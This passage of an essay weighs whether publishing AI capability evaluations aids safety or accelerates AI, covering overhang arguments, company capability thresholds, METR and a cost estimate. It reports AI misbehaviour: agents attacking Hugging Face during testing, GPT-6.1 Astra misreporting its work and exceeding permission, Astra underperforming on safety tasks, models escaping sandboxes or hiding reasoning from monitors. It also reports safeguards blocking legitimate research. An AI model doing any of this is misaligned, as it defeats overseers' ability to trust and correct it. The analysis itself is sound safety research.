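An OpenAI study from November 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, partly supports Pachocki. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture let models do more without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

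If so, Habryka identified only one of the causes. Ordinary progress in pretraining also makes reasoning less readable, so speeding up almost any part of AI would make monitoring stop working sooner.

If the program that grades a model during training can see the model's reasoning, it may reward reasoning that merely looks good and so teach the model to hide the rest. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI accidentally let graders see the reasoning in some of its training, and that Anthropic did the same with several models. The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which found no sign that the error had made the models' reasoning harder to monitor.

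The attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence both for and against Christiano's views. OpenAI's models carried it out autonomously, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading their reasoning was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened. That is the benefit Christiano expected from readable agents. But he had also written that even the models of 2023 would avoid a plan people considered unacceptable. He also thought agents might become as useful as humans before they seriously began to cheat on their rewards, but companies that build training environments already put great effort into graders that models can't fool.

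Publishing a test task speeds up the kind of progress Habryka warned about if developers train on it, and Christiano's point about readable steps does not justify publishing such a task. His point gives some support to publishing a scaffold, though less if much of the model's reasoning is hidden.

### Whether early work also speeds up later work

The payback fraction can also be negative. At −0.3, a day of acceleration now would bring the dangerous date forward by 1.3 days. Christiano noted that the fraction must average zero across all areas of AI, because bringing everything forward by a day also brings the dangerous date forward by a day. He thought the fraction was positive in neglected areas, which can easily grow later, and negative in areas that already get a lot of investment.

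*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that AI progress compounds, so a small speed-up now could bring catastrophe much closer. People who build agents today learn how to build better ones, earn money to reinvest, and leave behind tools and training tasks for others. Conjecture also sees no clear line between using up an overhang and discovering new capabilities. Christiano knew of the argument from momentum, but thought that both theory and the previous ten years pointed strongly the other way.

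The two sides had already disagreed about ChatGPT. Christiano had used the overhang argument to defend early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. The reply was that people had underestimated language models and would have realised this anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, so if the reply is right, ChatGPT brought the race forward by a few months. Even that can leave companies with staff and data centres they wouldn't otherwise have had.

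The perplexity figures suggest that Christiano was right about the overhang in 2023. If they are accurate, OpenAI got almost three years of progress out of roughly the same level of pretraining. But there is little sign that using up the overhang slowed the company down. Its pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and thezvi thinks progress is accelerating. This doesn't refute Christiano, since progress might now be even faster if developers had started on agents later.

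However, Christiano's reason for expecting a high payback fraction has weakened. Agents are no longer neglected, as developers' spending on training environments shows. By his rule, the payback fraction for agents should now be much lower than 0.5, and for coding agents it could well be negative.

Some overhang probably remains in long, messy tasks that are hard to score. A participant in the 2025 forum thread about METR and the AI Village guessed that the overhang had shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4. But he could imagine that spending far more on running existing models would show what ordinary use would look like 6 to 12 months later.

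Agents can also help build their successors. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. As OpenAI's Boaz Barak said when the company published its perplexity figures, clever ideas make models better, and better models are better at coming up with clever ideas. The more of the research agents do, the more any speedup now will accelerate later progress.

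### What a day is worth in 2026

The later period Christiano described has partly arrived, and people do seem to value time more now than they did earlier. OpenAI released its perplexity figures as a step towards *pacing*, in which developers would agree on limits to how fast they advance. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped the field could agree on such limits. Microsoft then published a figure for its own model on the same test.

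This supports Christiano's guess that policy would respond to capabilities, and it makes his trade look better in hindsight. Anyone who gave up a day in 2023 for half a day in 2026 may have done well. The same trade is less attractive in 2026, because the day given up is now more valuable. Suppose a day in 2026 is worth four days in 2023 and the most valuable day still to come is worth eight. Then *v* is only 2, so the payback fraction would have to be at least 0.5 for the trade to break even, and that fraction has probably fallen.

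Calls for pacing may not lead to much. Anthropic has also made one, but the prospectus for its share sale says that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". *A note about differential technological development* imagines a researcher who advances capabilities now, to have an artificial mind to study, and promises to pause at the brink. The essay criticises this plan and doubts that it would work. It also suggests that new fields often advance through people young enough to see a problem afresh, after others have cleared up some of the confusion. If alignment is like that, a rush of researchers in the final year can't replace decades of earlier work.

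Faster progress would do less harm if a binding agreement made developers stop at a fixed level of ability until safeguards were ready, because the pause could last longer to make up for reaching that level early. With a pause of only six months, or none, faster progress would still leave less time to prepare safeguards.

Later days are also worth less if the AI systems of the time are poor at safety research. OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing, thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI has no evidence that Astra did this strategically, and one of its researchers thinks the model may find such tasks dubious. But when OpenAI's staff first noticed the problem in their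 own safety work, Astra's written reasoning usually showed no obvious decision to do worse.

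## What public knowledge of capabilities does for safety

Publishing what agents can do may be worth some acceleration of capabilities if people use the information to make AI safer. Developers can add safeguards when a model reaches a certain capability level, officials can write rules or intervene, and experts and the public can judge more accurately how capable AI is. Each of these requires much more than the test itself, and even a good test won't improve safety if nobody acts on the result.

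### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Several AI companies have published safety policies with *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards. For a threshold to reduce risk, the test has to detect the ability in time, the company has to accept that its model has crossed the threshold, and the new safeguards have to work. The second step is the most likely to fail, because companies usually write their own thresholds, run most of the tests and judge the results, and they lose money if they have to delay a model.

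OpenAI did accept the result with GPT-6 Astra. Its Preparedness Framework rates a model's cyber abilities as Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra was its first model to cross the threshold. It released Astra two days later, but at first reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful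 cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also slow or stop ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including long agent runs that have nothing to do with security.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen these flaws in training, so it made its own test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra attacked a hardened browser and operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox, which is meant to contain malicious code, and ran commands on the underlying computer.

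The perfect benchmark score contributed little to this decision, because it couldn't show how much further Astra's ability went and may have come partly from memorised answers. OpenAI got its most convincing evidence from private tests, some of which were open-ended attacks on real software. It planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test Astra too, but it based the designation on its own investigation. Open-ended testing therefore mattered a lot here, but the tests didn't have to be public or run by outsiders.

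The threshold itself did have to be public so that outsiders could compare what OpenAI does with what it promised. The company first published its framework in December 2023, long before its models came near the Critical level.

It's harder to say how much of OpenAI's caution came from the threshold. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused some training for two weeks and kept a large reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Some of that delay would have happened whatever Astra scored. The limits on access are easier to trace to the threshold, and OpenAI has kept using them. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find and exploit flaws, to vetted security customers only. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, the model has helped develop working attacks on 588 previously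 unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, though outsiders have verified little of this.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic limits access to its models in a similar way. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 put the model above CB-1 and, "with some uncertainty", below CB-2. Anthropic released the model in two versions. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky requests, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations.

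These safeguards inconvenience users. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model. Anthropic probably wouldn't frustrate paying biologists this way if it didn't take the threshold seriously.

The evidence on CB-2 comes partly from open-ended exercises with human experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, describes the exercises for Mythos 5.2, in which participants worked with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But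 no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees that the model is below CB-2, but wants Anthropic to say what score would have put it above.

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI research, which has been harder to apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes it as the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI. On 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling that the company could attribute to AI. A METR review published on 5 November found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). On 9 November Anthropic still judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, hadn't met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day,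 in a filing for its share sale, it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where Anthropic's research is going. But thezvi thinks Anthropic had no basis for confidence that Mythos 5.2 was below the line of 2 times, because METR put the acceleration from AI at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. METR's estimate was for a stronger internal model, which helps Anthropic's case a little, but an estimate with that range is still poor evidence of being below 2. Under METR's safety-margin rule, an estimate of 1.9 would have failed with a margin of 0.1.

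An outsider may well have made a difference here, although Anthropic had already told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. But METR's review wasn't a public test. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers, then redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that withholding those details makes METR's work harder to check. Still, no developer can train a model on a review like that, so it avoids most of the harm that critics fear from public benchmarks.

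The finding also has to lead to action. Limiting customers' access helps against criminals who want a cyber weapon, but it does little about AI research speeding up inside the company. The obvious safeguard in that case is to slow down, but Anthropic dropped its pledge to do so when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

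A company can therefore keep a threshold but change what happens when a model crosses it, or change the threshold itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for both AI research and new weapons. The new versions may be better, but frequent changes make it hard for outsiders to hold a company to its commitments. McCandlish has promised a report with new safety steps, and that report will be a better test of the threshold than the announcement that Anthropic had met it.

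### Why METR measures capabilities

David Rein told AXRP that METR is mainly concerned that AI systems could take over most of the work of improving AI, which could make progress extremely fast. A single company might gain enormous power. Its arguments that its AI is safe might also stop being valid before anyone noticed, for example because the AI had learned exactly how evaluators test it. METR focuses on software and machine-learning tasks partly because those skills matter most in this scenario.

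Rein would like to forecast when this might happen but thinks it is very hard, which is why much of METR's work focuses on how good AI systems are now. Even that is difficult, and METR's staff disagree about it. As a rough guide, he says METR would become much more concerned at a time horizon of 40 hours, or about a week of work, because developers might then be able to delegate whole projects to AI.

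METR warns that its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, so its best-known chart can't currently show whether a model has reached the level Rein mentions. The review of Anthropic comes much closer to answering METR's question because it examines the speed of research directly.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, thinks developers also test at the wrong time. She told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a company should decide whether a larger model is safe to train before training starts, because once the model exists, thieves can steal it and staff will want to use it. She even suggested that testing before release could do harm if it delays the release, because outsiders then wait longer to examine the model and raise the alarm. Above all, she doesn't want companies to have internal models far beyond anything outsiders have checked.

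The incidents of 2026 support her. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, many of the known security incidents with agents involved internal OpenAI models that the company never planned to release. A public test like the AI Village, which runs models that anyone can buy, wouldn't have covered those internal models.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but that it wasn't always honest about what it had done. It also continued without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

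These findings concern what the model tends to do, so the case supports propensity evaluation. A capability test would have counted the same behaviour in the model's favour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and "laziness", in which a model gives up when it meets resistance. If she's right, a developer that pursues high scores on hard tasks may end up with a model that exceeds those limits.

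OpenAI had recently put more work into tests of this kind. After the Hugging Face attack, it took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation its agents had been working on, and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when it couldn't solve the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, while the original GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also requires an alignment evaluation before internal use of models of this class, which partly meets what Barnes asked for.

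OpenAI privately ran its own tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, so the decision didn't depend on publicity or an outside tester. But open-ended tasks are probably important for finding such behaviour. A model can only overstep its permission if the task gives it some freedom, and longer work gives it more opportunities to misreport what it did. The false claims that the Village's agents emailed to charities are a public example of the same problem.

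### False reassurance

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised more basic objections to relying on capability evaluations when Open Philanthropy asked him in 2023 about its planned call for benchmarks. He said there was a good chance evaluations would give people a false sense of security. He also thought nobody had a workable plan for what to do when a test found dangerous capabilities.

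Barnett and Thiergart (2024), two researchers at the same institute, later supported his first point in detail. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they argue that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, in a cybersecurity benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could retry. The 5% result had greatly understated the model's ability, though scaffolds have rarely added nearly that much on general coding tests.

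A model might also recognise a published test and deliberately do a mediocre job. Barnes raised this possibility about METR's tests in her 80,000 Hours interview, though she didn't think it was likely at the time. An evaluator would see the same low score whether the model was weak or underperforming on purpose. Publishing a test makes it easier to recognise, because descriptions of it end up in the training data.

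In Anthropic's recent tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated more often than earlier Claude models did. Anthropic concedes that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

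False reassurance comes mainly from low scores. Evaluators can reduce it by attributing each failure only to the agent and scaffold they tested.

Soares's second objection is harder to answer. He expected developers who found dangerous capabilities either to carry on into disaster or to realise they were in deep trouble and slow down a great deal. He wanted people to work on hard limits for AI capabilities right away. He thought evaluations could help set those limits and check that developers keep to them, but he didn't expect people to use them that way.

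By 2026 developers had a partial plan for dangerous cyber abilities. They restrict access, monitor the model and delay the release by a few weeks. No company has yet committed to a comparable plan for AI that speeds up its own development. Soares was too pessimistic about misuse, but so far he has been right about the danger that worries METR most.

### Laws and officials

Governments can learn about capabilities without public tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, and METR both tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. But most legislators never see private results, and they need evidence they can cite in public debate. Despite their doubts, Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations can give people in policy debates a shared reference point.

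Some official reports use public measurements. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 governments, has used METR's time horizons to describe how fast agents are improving. Officials therefore have the information, but this doesn't show that any government changed a decision because of it.

Laws mostly rely on training compute, a cruder measure than capability tests. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can also designate models below that level, and the criteria it may consider include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Agent evaluations could therefore help the Commission decide which models face the stricter duties, including model evaluation.

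California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives companies' own thresholds some legal force. Large developers have to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they break it. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The law therefore makes it riskier for a company to ignore a threshold it has crossed, but not much harder to change a threshold before reaching it.

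The weakest step on this route seems to be the one from knowing to acting. In an online exchange in early 2025, Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, argued that no scientific result would replace advocacy. She thought lawmakers know too little about AI to draw conclusions from a score, so results have to come with recommendations and a policy. Another participant had come to believe that benchmarks don't convince policymakers at all, and that a high score would not lead to action. The software developer Jim Babcock replied that evaluations also help experts understand the situation.

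In 2024, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, worried that people were working on evaluations because something had to be done and evaluations were easy to start. He thought a good evaluation should be rigorous, show progress over a wide range of ability, measure something clearly worrying and prompt a useful response. He often saw proposals that met none of these criteria. He wrote that tests of whether AI can automate machine-learning research worry only people who already believe in catastrophic risk. One commenter disagreed, arguing that many people who dismiss that risk as science fiction might reconsider if AI began to automate its own development.

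METR's time horizon does well on Ngo's second criterion, since the tasks range from seconds to many hours. OpenAI's Critical threshold is a single cutoff, but it concerns an ability that would worry almost anyone and comes with a response. The AI Village lacks the rigour Ngo wanted, but he also predicted that demonstrations, model releases and "warning shots" would usually drive action better than evaluations, which favours the Village. However, the Village tries both to produce insight and to persuade people, and he thought such a project would probably do neither well. Despite his criticism, Ngo supported funding talented people to work on evaluations.

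The events of 2026 fit his prediction about warning shots fairly well. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about incidents. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that a Senate subcommittee scheduled a hearing on "Rogue AI" for the same week that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Florida's attorney general had also asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks. Testing did produce this warning, though not in the way evaluators intend, since the attack took place during a capability evaluation.

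Even so, the federal government has mostly encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat. That record supports Elmore's view. Measurements may still help officials who have already decided to act, because their rules must refer to something.

### What experts and the public believe

A test can change beliefs only if people hear about the result, trust it and apply it to AI more generally. The last step seems the most likely to fail, since many people may judge AI only by what it can do today.

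The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, finds that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Supporters of evaluations can reasonably take this as a sign that better measurement is needed, but a shortage of published scores can't be the whole explanation, because the experts could presumably have looked up many of those results. They may not follow the scores closely, or may doubt that benchmarks reflect real work. If so, a test on realistic tasks would help more than another leaderboard.

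Using AI doesn't reliably give people an accurate view of it either. The open-source developers in METR's trial thought afterwards that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down. Rein told AXRP that this result made him less certain what a given time horizon would mean for the speed of AI research. The result is also a reason to doubt Gabriel Alfour's suggestion that people can learn enough by watching ChatGPT improve.

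There is good evidence that messages about AI can change how worried people are. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat made readers more concerned about catastrophe, without making them less concerned about immediate harms. However, these readers were told what to worry about, while people who see a demonstration have to work it out from what the agent does. Greater concern also doesn't mean that people's views are more accurate.

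No published experiment appears to test whether watching AI agents at work changes people's views. The argument that the Village educates the public therefore relies on anecdotes and its team's impressions. These could easily be misleading, because people who seek out a stream of AI agents are unlikely to be typical.

An experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to see a short film of the Village, METR's chart, or something unrelated, then ask them to predict which tasks agents will manage within a year. Asking again a month later would show whether any change lasted, and checking the predictions at the end of the year would show whether the film or chart had made people more accurate. About 1,600 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share who give a particular answer. At $2 per response, the first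 round would cost around $10,000, about as much as the Village spends on computing and infrastructure in a month.

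## How to estimate what an evaluation changes

An evaluation's effects include only what wouldn't have happened without it. A commenter on Paul Christiano's 2023 post *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* therefore put the question of what people would have tried anyway ahead of everything else Christiano had raised.

The commenter's example was ChaosGPT, a version of the AutoGPT agent that somebody had told to destroy humanity. It failed, but people could try the same thing with each stronger model. An evaluator who tries it first, carefully and in a controlled environment, improves on what would soon have happened anyway. The commenter thought this held even if much of the rest of Christiano's post was wrong. But an evaluator who builds a better ChaosGPT than any user would have built, or builds it much earlier, can't rely on this argument and has to weigh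 the costs and benefits in full.

The commenter admitted that nobody knows in advance what others will try. The reasoning can also become circular. If each big AI company builds a dangerous agent because it expects the others to, all of them can claim that it would have happened anyway. The commenter wasn't worried about this with ChaosGPT, since somebody was going to build it whatever the companies did. The worry is greater with expensive tests, which few organisations can afford to run.

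### Substitution

*Substitution* is the extent to which someone else would have built a similar test anyway. If substitution is complete, the evaluator's test changes nothing.

In the forum thread about the Princeton and Carnegie Mellon grants, a commenter argued that a new benchmark adds less for developers than for members of the public trying to understand where AI is heading. Developers who want a target can aim at other benchmarks of similar quality, so a new one mostly replaces those, whereas the public has less to go on. The commenter offered this only as a first impression, and thought acceleration might become a bigger concern as AI gets closer to having major effects.

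One participant in *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?* suggested that AI companies already have many internal benchmarks whose results the public never sees, so an open benchmark informs society without helping the companies much. Another wrote that capabilities "are not bottlenecked on benchmarks". Neither gave any data, but the market for training environments supports their view. A developer that buys hundreds of copies of websites to train agents on already knows, without a nonprofit's benchmark, that agents struggle with websites.

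Christiano believed something similar about ideas for building agents. He noted that several people independently discovered chain of thought within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI's staff had discussed it before training GPT-3. He thought LangChain and AutoGPT also had several independent precursors.

A test does less good and less harm if another group would have run a similar one anyway. If that group would have published the same finding a month later, the public gains only a month's notice. An evaluator who discounts the harm for this reason must also discount the benefit, though not necessarily by the same amount, because each discount depends on what would have taken the test's place.

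| What happens without the test | What developers lose | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|
| Another group soon publishes a similar one | Very little | Very little |
| Developers use similar tests of their own in private | Very little | Most of the information |
| A company stages a flattering demonstration | Very little | An independent account of the failures |
| Nobody measures the ability for years | A target and a record of their agents' failures | All of the information |

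Defenders of public tests mostly have private testing in mind, and their argument is strong for that case. When another group is about to publish a similar test, the evaluator does almost no harm but also almost no good, so the work is a poor use of a large grant.

However, investors don't usually see a company's private tests, so a result that is new to the public is often new to them too. A participant in the same thread pointed out that a benchmark designed to convince doubters will also convince the ones who might then fund AI developers. Even if private testing means that a published test adds little to developers' training, the published result can still attract money.

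### A rough calculation

A simple formula shows how much depends on these assumptions. It's an invented illustration, and so are the numbers below. The cost of a test, in days of lost preparation time, is

C = A × (1 − s) × (1 − v × c)

Here *A* is the number of days by which the test would speed up AI if there were no substitute, and *s* is the share of this speed-up that would have happened anyway. As in Christiano's argument about overhang, *c* is the payback fraction and *v* is the value of a later day, measured in present days. The benefit is

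G = B × (1 − t)

*B* is the value of the public information, measured as the number of days of preparation time worth giving up for it, and *t* is the share of this benefit that would have come without the test. The test does more good than harm if *G* is larger than *C*.

Suppose a test would speed up AI by ten days if nothing could replace it. An optimist assumes that 80% of this speedup would have happened anyway, that slower progress later will offset half of the rest, and that later days matter as much as present ones. The net speedup is then 10 × 0.2 × 0.5, or one day. A pessimist assumes that only 20% would have happened anyway and that none of the rest will be offset, so the net speedup is 10 × 0.8 × 1, or eight days. The pessimist's estimate is eight times the optimist's, although both start from the same ten days.

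Other assumptions give other answers, again with *A* at ten days:

| Substitution share *s* | Payback fraction *c* | Value of a later day *v* | Cost in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | Any | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | Any | 8 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 4 | −8 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 1 | 10.4 |

If the estimated harm from a speed-up is negative, the speed-up is a benefit, as Christiano thought it might be for agents. Anyone who accepts that estimate should want less substitution, because substitution would reduce the benefit.

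The benefit required to justify the test depends on *t*. If 80% of the benefit would have come anyway, the information must be worth more than 5 days on the optimist's assumptions and more than 40 on the pessimist's. If only 20% would have come anyway, the thresholds fall to 1.25 and 10 days. A test that makes public something companies have kept to themselves can therefore pass even under fairly pessimistic assumptions about acceleration.

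Using a single substitution share can hide where the harm comes from. Suppose that six of the ten days come from developers training on the tasks, with 90% substitution, and four come from new investment, with 30%. After substitution, training accounts for 0.6 days and investment for 2.8, before any payback. Keeping the tasks secret would remove only the 0.6 days.

*A* also has to be an average over all possible outcomes. If one test in a hundred sets off a boom that brings AI forward by 500 days and the other 99 do nothing, the average is five days per test. People who think of ImageNet will therefore guess too high, and people who think of a typical forgotten benchmark will guess too low.

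The formula leaves out the direct harm an evaluation can do to outside systems, which is separate from acceleration. Some evaluations did such harm in 2026. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) describes one case, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing.

### What is known about the inputs

None of the inputs is measured directly. The evidence is probably best for *s*, because developers' spending on training environments shows that they have many alternatives to public benchmarks. But this evidence covers the industry as a whole and doesn't provide a share for any particular test. It is also more informative about coding and office software than about fundraising or running a shop.

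The release of Claude Opus 4.5 gives some evidence about *t*. METR's chart showed the size of the improvement perhaps a few weeks before users discovered it themselves, so much of the benefit would have come anyway for a model that anyone can try. *t* could be close to zero for a model that a company keeps internal.

There is no good estimate of *A* in days, even for SWE-bench. The payback fraction for agents has probably fallen since 2023, and the value of a later day is still a guess.

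Some data could make the last guess less arbitrary. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* describes 521 papers and posts on AI safety from 2019 to 2025. A language model scored 477 of them for how strongly their main result depended on access to the most capable models of the time. If most good safety work needs such models, that's a reason to value later days more highly. But researchers may use the newest model because it's convenient, and a dependence score doesn't measure how many present days a later one is worth.

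### Christiano's "wild guess"

Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration. He didn't derive this from a model. He thought that realistic improvements in people's understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent, and gave reasons to expect the harm from acceleration to be much smaller.

He thought the people trying hardest to speed up AI were already running short of computing power, money and trained scientists, so getting more people excited would add less and less. He thought the responses of governments and companies to risk depended more on consensus and clarity, which better information could provide. He also expected people outside the field to learn more from published results than those who work with the models every day.

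He also thought that progress had come mainly from larger and more efficient models, and hadn't depended much on researchers knowing exactly what the models could and couldn't do. If so, published results would speed up progress mainly by attracting investment, and slower progress later, when further scaling became harder, would offset part of that gain. He noticed that people blame AI's speed on many things, from media attention to popular products. Together, these supposed causes seemed to explain far more than all of the variation in the pace of progress.

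That last argument is a reason to doubt claims that a single benchmark caused a large speed-up. It also applies to claimed benefits, since laws, company policies and public opinion have many causes and a single test can't account for much of any of them. Christiano thought information about capabilities was exceptionally important for dealing with risk, but his evidence was mostly his own judgement about what drives policy.

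Some of his reasons are weaker now. Developers work hard to find where agents fail and buy tasks to train them out of those failures, so detailed knowledge of limitations matters more. Agents are also no longer neglected, which makes payback less likely. But companies are spending so much that one more excited investor probably makes even less difference than in 2023.

Christiano also expected the benefits to change. He thought they would be largest over the next few years, while AI could still surprise people, and that dangerous abilities would become increasingly obvious in the longer term. He made an exception for major warning shots, which could drive policy without measurement. The attack on Hugging Face was arguably one. By his reasoning, people will now learn from events some of what published tests could once have taught them.

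His ratio is therefore a poor guide to a new test in 2026. It may have been wrong even in 2023, because it was a wild guess, and he could easily have overestimated the benefits by a factor of five and underestimated the harms by a factor of two. The true ratio would then have been between 0.5 and 1, and publishing would have done no net good.

Christiano also had a stake in the answer, since he had helped to start ARC Evals and wrote the post at the team's request. He acknowledged that it might look suspicious for so many considerations to favour sharing. He explained that he had supported the project because he already believed its benefits were large. That's reasonable, but it means his support for the project isn't separate evidence of those benefits.

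### The reversal test

In the discussion of *My pitch for the AI Village*, Daniel Kokotajlo defended publication with a *reversal test* and gave no estimate. He asked his critics whether, if it's bad for people to learn more about what AI can do, he should suppress such information and advise AI companies to stop sharing it. Most people worried about AI would find that advice alarming. Those who do, but still oppose publication, would have to explain why the present amount of information happens to be right and both more and less would be worse.

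The critic answers that an evaluator who builds a test may also give companies an easy way to improve, and this explains the difference. A company that already knows its agent invents email addresses gains nothing when the public finds out, so in the formula *A* is close to zero, while *B* is unchanged. If an evaluator instead releases a thousand scored email tasks, *A* may be large even though the public learns the same fact.

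The exchange led to a fairer version of the test, which is about information that isn't already widely known inside the companies. If an evaluator discovered an easy way to make agents twice as reliable and nobody else had noticed it, it would be much less obvious that keeping quiet was wrong. ARC Evals did withhold its agents' designs in 2023.

Suppressing information, unlike not producing it, may also require people to mislead others, and it damages trust when they find out. Someone can therefore consistently oppose both building a new benchmark and hiding an old result.

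The reversal test works well against anyone who thinks public knowledge of AI capabilities is itself harmful, but it does little against a critic who objects to a particular test because developers can run it repeatedly. To separate the two positions, one can ask whether the evaluator would be willing to give developers the test and never publish the results. Kokotajlo's case rests on public awareness, so by his own argument withholding the results would lose the main benefit and keep the main harm.

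### Open Philanthropy's survey

Open Philanthropy tried to find out whether its own estimate was unusually optimistic. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra wanted to launch the call for agent benchmarks alongside a second call for other research on the real-world effects of language models. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer but thought the benefits outweighed this. She worried about the *unilateralist's curse*, which arises when any one of several people can do something that affects everyone. The most optimistic person acts, and is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

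Suppose a project is harmful, and each of five funders has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that at least one pays for it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, even though most funders will usually have judged it correctly. The usual remedy is for each funder to ask the others first and go along with the majority.

Cotra wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full time on existential risk from AI for several years. She sent them a page on the risks and benefits and about four pages on the projects she expected to fund. Thirty replied. Leaving aside whether the money could do more good elsewhere, they judged the plan as follows:

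| Overall view | Respondents |
|---|---|
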